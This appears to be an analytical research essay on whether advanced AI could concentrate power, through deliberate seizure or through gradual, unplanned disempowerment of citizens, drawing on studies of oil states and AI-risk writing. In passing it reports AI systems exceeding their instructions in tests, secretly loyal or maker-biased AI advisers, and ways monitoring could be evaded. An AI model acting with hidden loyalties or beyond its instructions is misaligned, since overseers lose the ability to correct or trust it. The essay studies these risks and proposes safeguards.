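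The Defense Department awarded $800 million in AI contracts in July 2025. Suppliers that run their models on their own servers had more leverage than Meta. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it intended neither but wanted permission for every lawful use. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

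The dispute shows that a developer can refuse a government and get at least temporary help from a court. It also shows the limits of refusing, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order and said it contained similar restrictions. The dispute does not establish that anyone wanted AI in order to escape the constitution. An elected government can also reasonably object to a private company deciding how it may defend the country, and a company with that power would need checks too.

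Leaked documents described a system built by the Chinese company GoLaxy that monitors millions of social media posts a day and generates personalised replies. Rozenshtein says the Chinese government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. This is evidence that the state uses AI, but not that Xi Jinping personally controls it. Xi still has to manage powerful human subordinates. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking general under him.

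## Concentration that nobody plans

Checks on power could fail because a president takes personal command of military AI, but they could also fail through decisions made for other reasons, such as to cut a company's wage bill or clear a ministry's backlog. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in this second way, even if AI improves slowly and no person or machine tries to take over.

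Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why large institutions mostly serve people. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people for work, taxes and ideas, so an institution that ruins its people weakens itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the steering and is easy to overlook because every society has had it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many actors and no single defining event.

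### Governments that stop needing their citizens

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. AI could change this through ordinary cost-cutting. If one firm replaces staff with cheaper AI, its competitors have to follow or lose customers, and managers who would rather keep their staff may lose their own jobs. Students and employers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, so the replacement happens sooner.

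Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states look after ordinary people because people bring in revenue and can threaten a government's hold on power. Schools, roads and fair courts make citizens more productive, so they pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, the same spending would bring in much less.

Suppose a government with a revenue of 100 could save 5 by closing schools, but the closures would eventually cut what citizens pay in tax by a tenth. If citizens supply 90 of the 100, the closures cost 9 in lost tax, so even a government that cared only about its budget would keep the schools open. If citizens supply 40 and AI companies the other 60, the closures cost only 4, and the same government would close the schools.

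Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money is the obvious remedy. It could keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also give the state leverage over its citizens, who would depend on its payments. Competition between countries makes the remedy harder to keep up, because a state that spends its AI revenue on its people may fall behind one that spends it on more AI.

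Technology has redistributed power before without anyone planning it. Drago and Laine recount how the scarcity of bronze let a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominate ancient battlefields. Iron was easier to obtain, so rulers could arm much of the population, and power spread out again.

However, governments have other reasons to serve people. Politicians compete for pensioners' votes, for example, even though pensioners do little paid work. Voters might restrain a government long after it stopped needing their taxes, so the argument also requires elections to become less effective.

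### Citizens who cannot see what is happening

Voters can correct a government only if they know roughly what it is doing and can act together. 80,000 Hours describes several ways in which AI could prevent this, some without any ill will. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Companies might keep their systems' abilities secret because publishing them would leak sensitive information. An AI adviser might favour the company that built it because the company trained it to, or because its training skewed it by accident and nobody checked.

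Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and recommend content too, so an idea could survive because they spread it easily, even if it is bad for people.

In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it is a small example of a personality spreading between models without anyone intending it.

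Both changes appear in Hadshar's example of elections that continue while a few oligarchs make the decisions. Voters without jobs have little to bargain with, and those who rely on biased AI may never hear of the people party insiders ruled out.

80,000 Hours tells a similar story with invented companies and dates. In 2029 the American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, citizens' AI advisers defend the merger, and the president's proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly seize the council but don't need to.

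Some of what happens in this story is deliberate, since the leading company's AI quietly favours its owner and the executives strengthen their position as they go. But the executives succeed with the help of officials who fear China, citizens who believe their advisers and a president who backs down, none of whom is trying to put a few executives in charge.

### The evidence from oil states

No government has yet drawn most of its revenue from AI, but several have drawn most of theirs from oil. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if it gets much of its revenue from a resource like oil instead of from its people's work. On one common definition, the money comes from abroad and goes straight to the state, and only a few people are needed to produce it. A highly automated economy would meet the last condition. Whether it met the others would depend on who bought the AI and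 how much of the profit the state collected.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the effect using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of its economy. States that relied more on fuel exports had lower democracy scores five years later, after allowing for their earlier score, income, religion and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Reliance as heavy as Kuwait's or Nigeria's was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower.

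Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its revenue goes to them rather than to the state. The taxation part of the theory is more doubtful. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but found little evidence that they had ever led people to demand democracy.

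Ross's result depends on comparing countries with one another. Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences may explain both its oil dependence and its politics. A *fixed-effects* model avoids this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that when he ran one, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

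Haber and Menaldo (2011) made that kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to keep countries authoritarian, and judged that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered politically.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until 1949 only a handful of countries produced a significant amount of oil, so data from most of the two centuries could show little about its effect. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until producing countries nationalised their oil industries, mainly in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980 the other countries became democratic more than twice as often,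 and the difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

They also objected that the count of 53 countries had no comparison group. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same years.

Researchers still disagree about oil's political effects. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three standard measures of democracy and rights in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* But Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and judged that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

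If Andersen and Ross are right, oil's effect on politics depends on who receives the profits. The effect was small while foreign companies took them and larger once governments did. AI profits that stayed with the companies would therefore not make a government independent of its citizens the way oil revenue can, although they might make the companies too powerful for the government to control.

Most of this research concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, whereas the fear about AI is that existing democracies will decay. The oil record is more reassuring about existing democracies. In Ross's model, an oil find worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or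 the United States. Drago and Laine likewise cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those already fairly democratic did not.

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, when it discovered oil. It saved much of the money in a public fund that is now worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. But oil supplies only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, so Norway still taxes its people, and it needs them as nurses, soldiers and engineers. Its example shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it depends on its citizens, but no country has tested whether a democracy would keep sharing once it no longer depended on them.

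Dictators with similar windfalls have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine draw on the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who found that oil-rich autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. If AI made surveillance and policing much more effective, rulers would fear revolt less and might lose this reason to provide for their people.

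### Whether the premises hold in 2026

The economic argument requires AI to replace most human work, which has not happened. An August update to Stanford's "Canaries" study of employment (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread displacement of workers. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

This gap fits what Drago and Laine predicted in 2025. They expected large firms to stop hiring junior staff before dismissing anyone, because a hiring freeze is cheaper and less embarrassing than mass redundancies. Firms would then automate the more senior layers one at a time. But a gap among young workers does not show that these later stages will follow. Firms may find that AI cannot replace experienced staff, or that they run short of experienced staff if they never train any.

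Wages are an unreliable guide to how far the process has gone. In a model by the economists Korinek and Suh, pay first rises as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapses before automation is complete. In another version, where AI can never do some tasks, pay falls and later recovers. Good wages now would be compatible with either path.

Government revenue is a better test of the argument, because citizens are supposed to lose leverage when the sources of that revenue change. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when the budgets of rich countries start to look like those of oil states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, so the corporate share would have to rise more than sixfold to match it.

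The evidence on persuasion is more developed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. In a test with real money, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

Donating money is a real act, so this is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions. A skilled canvasser can talk to only a few people a day, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as it can pay for. But the argument about elections requires more than persuasive AI, because rival parties with equally good AI may largely cancel out each other's efforts, and voters can ignore messages. The danger is greater if one side has much better systems, or if people get most of their information from one company's AI adviser.

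### Whether powerful people would prevent it

Most people who hold power would lose from its extreme concentration, because only a few could hold that much of it. 80,000 Hours counts this among the reasons for optimism, since senators, newspaper owners and the heads of ordinary companies have influence to protect and the means to do so.

They may still be unable to act on that interest separately. Suppose each of ten companies can save 5 by replacing its staff, but the dismissed workers then buy less, which costs each of the ten companies 1. A company that replaces its staff therefore gains 4, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each saves 5 but loses 10, leaving it 5 worse off than if none had. Even so, a company that kept its staff while the other nine replaced theirs would be worse off by a further 4.

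Ten company heads can reach an agreement more easily than millions of workers, and a government can bind all of them by law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies a related weakness in their assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might provoke strikes, new laws or a collapse in demand long before the process was complete.

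Earlier elites did not always manage to protect themselves. The printing press helped move power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines helped move it from landowners to industrialists, even though the losers were rich and well connected. Even elites who resist successfully may protect only themselves. A country with thirty powerful families, each able to restrain the others, would avoid rule by one person without giving ordinary citizens any say.

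### Whether a few people would end up with the power

Citizens could lose power without any other people gaining it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who discuss AI and inequality usually assume power will pass to a small group of people, and neglect the possibility that it will pass to AI systems. AI systems' work may be too fast and complex for people to supervise, and some systems might own themselves.

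Power has concentrated, rather than just shifted, only if a few people could change what the AI systems do. An investor whose AI buys a railway has power over the railway if she can tell the AI to sell it. If a thousand AI systems trade railways among themselves and no owner understands the trades well enough to stop them, the owners are rich but don't control the railways.

| Who can redirect the AI systems | Citizens' position | Is power concentrated? |
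|---|---|---|
| A few owners or officials | Little or no influence | Yes |
| Many separate owners | Depends on how many people own some | No, or less so |
| A government that voters can still remove | Influence through elections | No |
| Nobody | Little or no influence | No |

The same process might pass through more than one of these outcomes. In Drago and Laine's account of a company, AI replaces junior staff first and then managers, until only the top executives are left to direct it. Control becomes more concentrated at every step. In the last stage, which they call speculative, the board replaces the executives with AI too. Control of the company then depends on whether the board can understand and overrule what the AI does.

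For now, people can still overrule AI. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it exceeded its instructions in tests. As long as owners can overrule their AI and only a few people own it, those few would benefit from citizens' loss of leverage. If AI became much harder to control, that loss would endanger the owners too.

### Whether someone still has to take the last step

Even if nobody plans the weakening of checks on power, one might argue that the path still ends in deliberate seizure, because somebody must eventually choose to exploit them. 80,000 Hours allows for this when it describes a power grab as a possible final step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes small disruptions that accumulate until one critical event causes the catastrophe, and a seizure could be such an event.

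But a company can use power that it never set out to seize. Suppose that a company comes to run a country's tax offices, hospitals and power stations because it does so more cheaply than anyone else. The government then tries to block one of its mergers, but finds that it cannot enforce the decision without the company's own systems, and the merger goes ahead. The executives wanted a larger business, as they always had. They had not planned to escape government control, and did not know that they could until the government failed to stop them.

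The argument is stronger where several such groups remain. A dominant company, a president and a wealthy investor may each be beyond the public's control yet able to obstruct one another. For one of them to rule alone, somebody would usually have to remove the others on purpose, but in Papazyan's model weaker contenders give up the contest. It is therefore easier to imagine unplanned concentration leading to rule by a few than to rule by one.

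Unplanned concentration would also be harder to detect than a plot. Investigators who suspect a coup can look for secret orders, but a company that grows by winning contracts leaves no evidence except the contracts. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change directly, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major decisions at large companies AI makes. A government with these figures could notice the change while it was still able to say no to the company.

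## What would decide between the paths

Institutional breakdown and deliberate seizure can each cause the other. Suppose a plotter has to get past three independent checks, each of which would stop him half the time. His chance of success is 12.5 per cent. If one of the checks lapses for reasons unrelated to him, his chance doubles to 25 per cent. If he would act only with at least a 20 per cent chance of success, the lapse also leads him to act.

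In the other direction, a person who seizes a leading company or a government gains money and control over information, and 80,000 Hours expects these to make it easier to gain more power. Seizure can also harm other countries. Davidson told AXRP that if power in the United States stays divided, American companies will compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps the price down. A dictator could order them all to charge the most that foreign buyers could pay, and countries with no other source of powerful AI would have to pay it.

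Seizing one institution still leaves rivals in the others. A company chief who secretly controls his company's AI must still contend with a president, other companies and foreign governments. 80,000 Hours warns that people who believe everyone else is gathering power may try to seize it first, and that publicity about the danger could set off such a scramble. A breakdown can therefore lead to a seizure, and the seizure to a struggle among factions. That struggle may not produce a single winner. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson imagines that Xi Jinping uses AI to make his rule permanent while the United States remains a democracy. The two countries then compete, or strike a deal that leaves the dictatorship in place.

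The experts Hadshar consulted for 80,000 Hours disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or the loss of reliable information matters most. Part of their disagreement may be about how fast AI will advance, how far one actor will get ahead, and whom automated forces will obey, none of which anyone knows yet.

### How fast AI advances

Elections and court cases take roughly the same time however fast technology changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was about 8 points, so at that rate the best score rises by three or four times that much during a two-year term in the US House of Representatives.

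Courts are quicker. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon about four months after he declared martial law, and at the current pace the best AI score rises by less than 5 points in that time. But if AI took over AI research and progress became ten times faster, the best score would rise by 47 points during a case of that length, more than it now rises in three years.

Fast AI progress would probably favour seizure over breakdown. Checks would fall behind without anyone attacking them, but companies need years to reorganise around AI, and governments need years to become dependent on the revenue. Someone who already controls the best AI could act much sooner. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that he would see no risk of an AI-enabled coup within five years if he did not expect AI to speed up its own development. In the fast case he describes, AI automates AI research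 within three years, a few people control superintelligent systems a year later, and a coup attempt follows a year after that.

Slow AI progress gives unplanned concentration time to develop, but it also gives voters and judges more chances to object. Seizure through democratic backsliding would also remain possible. Davidson thinks systems like today's could help an elected leader watch opponents and censor the internet, though they would not let him govern without other people.

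### How long one actor stays ahead

Leads have been short so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

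These figures count models rather than companies, so they make companies' leads look shorter than they are. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro replaced OpenAI's own o3 at the top of the index. The index also misses any model that a company uses internally without publishing results, and a plotter would be most likely to rely on such a model.

Another measure is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Anyone can download open-weight models, so this lag is roughly how long a company's advantage over the general public lasts.

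| Measured by | Date | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute | 2026, for a model released in June | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

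The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing. AISI found that the gap in cyber skills, previously between 6 and 10 months, had narrowed, while Epoch AI's overall figure rose slightly. The true lag may also be longer than measured. Epoch acknowledges that developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, the model AISI tested, significantly weaker in cyber skills than the strongest closed American models.

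Even a lag of eight months is short compared with the years an army needs to adopt new weapons. If lags stayed this short, rivals and the public would usually have comparable AI before anyone could exploit a lead by equipping an army with new weapons.

Automated research could end the pattern. Suppose a rival is two months behind the leader, which at 14 points a year is a difference of about 2 points. The leader then automates its research and advances ten times faster. By the time the rival does the same, two months later, the leader has gained 23 points, which would previously have taken twenty months. The rival is still two months behind, but the difference in ability is ten times larger. In the AI Futures Project's story about a company chief, OpenBrain's lead is only three to six months, not much longer than o1's, but it is decisive because AI is doing the research.

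The tenfold figure is invented, and 80,000 Hours notes that rapid self-improvement might stall, letting the others catch up, or might never start.

Whoever has a large lead in AI could seize power, but might not need to if the lead lasts. 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company began with 1 per cent of world output and doubled its output every year relative to everyone else's, it would be larger than the rest of the world combined after seven years. After fourteen, it would have more than 99 per cent of world output. It could do this without overthrowing anyone, although governments would have several years to break it up. But an executive who expects to lose the lead in six months would have to use it before then. Deliberate seizure is therefore most likely when a lead is large but insecure. When leads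 are small, any concentration is more likely to be unplanned, because close rivals press one another to replace people with AI.

### Who commands automated force

Davidson sees a sharp change once machines can completely replace soldiers and officials. From then on, the path depends on whom the machines obey.

If AI systems obey the head of state personally, the main danger is that the head of state will seize power. A president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step, whereas a company chief with a secretly loyal AI risks exposure. But the company chief has exclusive access to the best AI by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in its development to get that access. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that there are considerations on both sides and did not say which route was more likely in the United States. He is more worried about heads of state in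 countries such as China and Russia, where the ruler has already removed many of the checks on his power.

Splitting control of AI systems would make deliberate seizure harder. For instance, one company's AI could operate a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. A plotter would then need both systems to be loyal to him.

AI systems that reliably refused unlawful orders would block many seizures but do little to prevent unplanned concentration, since a company can become indispensable by winning contracts, without giving any unlawful orders. If governments solved only the problem of military obedience, institutional breakdown would be the more likely path.

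Any choice about what an automated army obeys decides in advance which side it will take in a crisis. Davidson and his interviewer discussed a case in which California illegally declares independence with the support of most Americans. An army that strictly obeyed the law could then protect a government that most people had good reason to leave.

### What the published probabilities measure

A few researchers have put numbers on deliberate seizure:

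| Source | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company chief uses AI to become dictator | AI does not itself take over; no end date | 2% to 20% |
| Davidson, on AXRP | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | None; no end date | 10% |
| Davidson, to the Future of Life Institute | An AI-enabled coup in the United States | Within 30 years | About 10% |
| The same interview | The risk in the United States from existing political trends | The same 30 years, leaving AI out | About 2% |

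The AI Futures Project's range covers the guesses of different team members, so it is not a margin of error around an agreed figure. It also assumes that AI does not take over. Someone who thought AI takeover 10 per cent likely would multiply the range by 0.9, which gives 1.8 to 18 per cent. A 50 per cent chance of takeover would give 1 to 10 per cent. The team says the probability would be higher if it included seizure by a group.

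Davidson called his 10 per cent estimate "very made up". He considered some conditions fairly likely, such as that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI. He put others below 50 per cent, including that an executive would do something as flagrant as planting a secret loyalty and that the plan would then work. Two steps at 40 per cent each give 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly in the range of 10. He also wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a company chief and a president are two separate routes.

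Adding his figure to the AI Futures Project's would count many of the same events twice. Imagine 100 possible futures, with AI taking over in 10 of them. A company chief becomes dictator in 9 of the other 90, matching an estimate of 10 per cent if AI doesn't take over. Suppose 6 of those 9 involve a coup in the United States, and a president or someone else carries out an American coup in 4 other futures, for a total of 10. Then 13 futures contain a coup or a company dictator, rather than the 20 suggested by adding the two estimates of 10 per cent.

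The estimates are not independent either, because the AI Futures Project's story draws heavily on work by Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, and Davidson commented on it. More importantly, neither source gives a probability for unplanned concentration, so the estimates can't be used to judge which path is more likely. They are evidence only that some people who have studied seizure closely consider it a serious possibility.

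### Which safeguards serve which path

Some safeguards are useful against only one kind of plotter, while others would help even if nobody was plotting.

| Safeguard | Seizure by a company chief | Seizure by a head of state | Unplanned concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Helps | Helps only if the loyalty is hidden | Little effect |
| Oversight of everyone who can alter a model | Helps | Little effect if he directs the overseers | Little effect |
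| Military AI that refuses unlawful orders | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Strong AI for courts and legislatures | Helps | Helps if someone enforces their decisions | Helps if they act in time |
| Disclosure of who uses which AI, and for what | Helps | Helps if he cannot classify it | Helps |
| A share of AI revenue for citizens | Little effect | Little effect | Helps, but makes citizens depend on the payer |

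The AI Futures Project's proposals mostly concern the company's chief executive. The project suggests that companies oversee every employee and make even their internal AI systems follow the company's published rules, so that no executive has a version that never refuses. Ideally, no single person or AI would understand the whole monitoring system, because anyone who did could work out how to evade it.

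Giving courts and legislatures strong AI is useful on every path because they could use the same tools to look for different problems. A legislative committee could use AI to check whether a new chain of command lets the president bypass his generals, or to estimate how many tax offices would stop working if one supplier withdrew. The committee would need AI from more than one company, because otherwise its advice might come from the supplier it was investigating.

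80,000 Hours supports giving the public access to the best AI only where this is safe. Wide access also helps attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack.

Other measures would spread power among countries. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no one government can decide who runs advanced AI. Refusing to sell advanced AI to autocracies might slow their rulers down, but Davidson expects China to eventually build its own and sell it to them.

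The number of AI projects also matters. Davidson argued in 2025 that several regulated companies would be safer than a single national project. But he thought that if the designers of a national project made preventing a coup an explicit aim, even that could make one less likely than it was at the time, when little constrained AI companies or the president's dealings with them.

Safeguards also have to withstand the people they are meant to restrain. Davidson thinks the danger could eventually pass, because if AI throughout the government and the army upheld a balance of power, nobody could stage a coup without the support of most of the population. On that view, rules that developers build into AI before governments depend on it matter more than rules that officials add later.

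### What to watch for

Many of the obvious warning signs would appear whether or not anyone planned to seize power. They include the signs Davidson suggests tracking, such as AI companies' revenues, the automation of government and the army, and standard measures of press freedom and fair elections. Other observations would better distinguish the two paths.

The clearest evidence would be how long one company keeps the lead in AI. If first place keeps changing between companies every few months even after AI does most AI research, the scenario in which the head of one company outpaces all rivals loses one of its main premises. If one company's lead lasts as long as GPT-4's did and keeps widening, that scenario becomes much more plausible. Investigators would need access to unreleased models to tell which is happening.

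Knowing who gains when checks fail would also help distinguish the two paths. If a court, a regulator and a newspaper all lose influence for unrelated reasons, and different people benefit each time, breakdown is the better explanation. Seizure is the better explanation if the same person benefits every time and helped cause each failure. Unlogged access to a powerful model at many companies suggests haste, but an executive who ends everyone else's unlogged access while keeping his own is probably keeping it on purpose.

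Another test is to offer someone what they say they want while keeping the check on their power. A minister who complains that judges delay urgent projects could be offered a court that rules within a week. He should accept if delay was the problem. If he refuses and finds a new objection to the judges, he more likely wants to escape their oversight.

Finding no plot is weak evidence that none exists, because plotters hide. The evidence becomes stronger if auditors from several companies, with full access and AI as good as the systems they are examining, search for years without finding one. If governments meanwhile lost the ability to enforce decisions against their suppliers, breakdown would have happened without a seizure. A struggle among factions would then be more likely if each supplier started to acquire automated forces of its own than if the suppliers shared the work and left one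 another alone.
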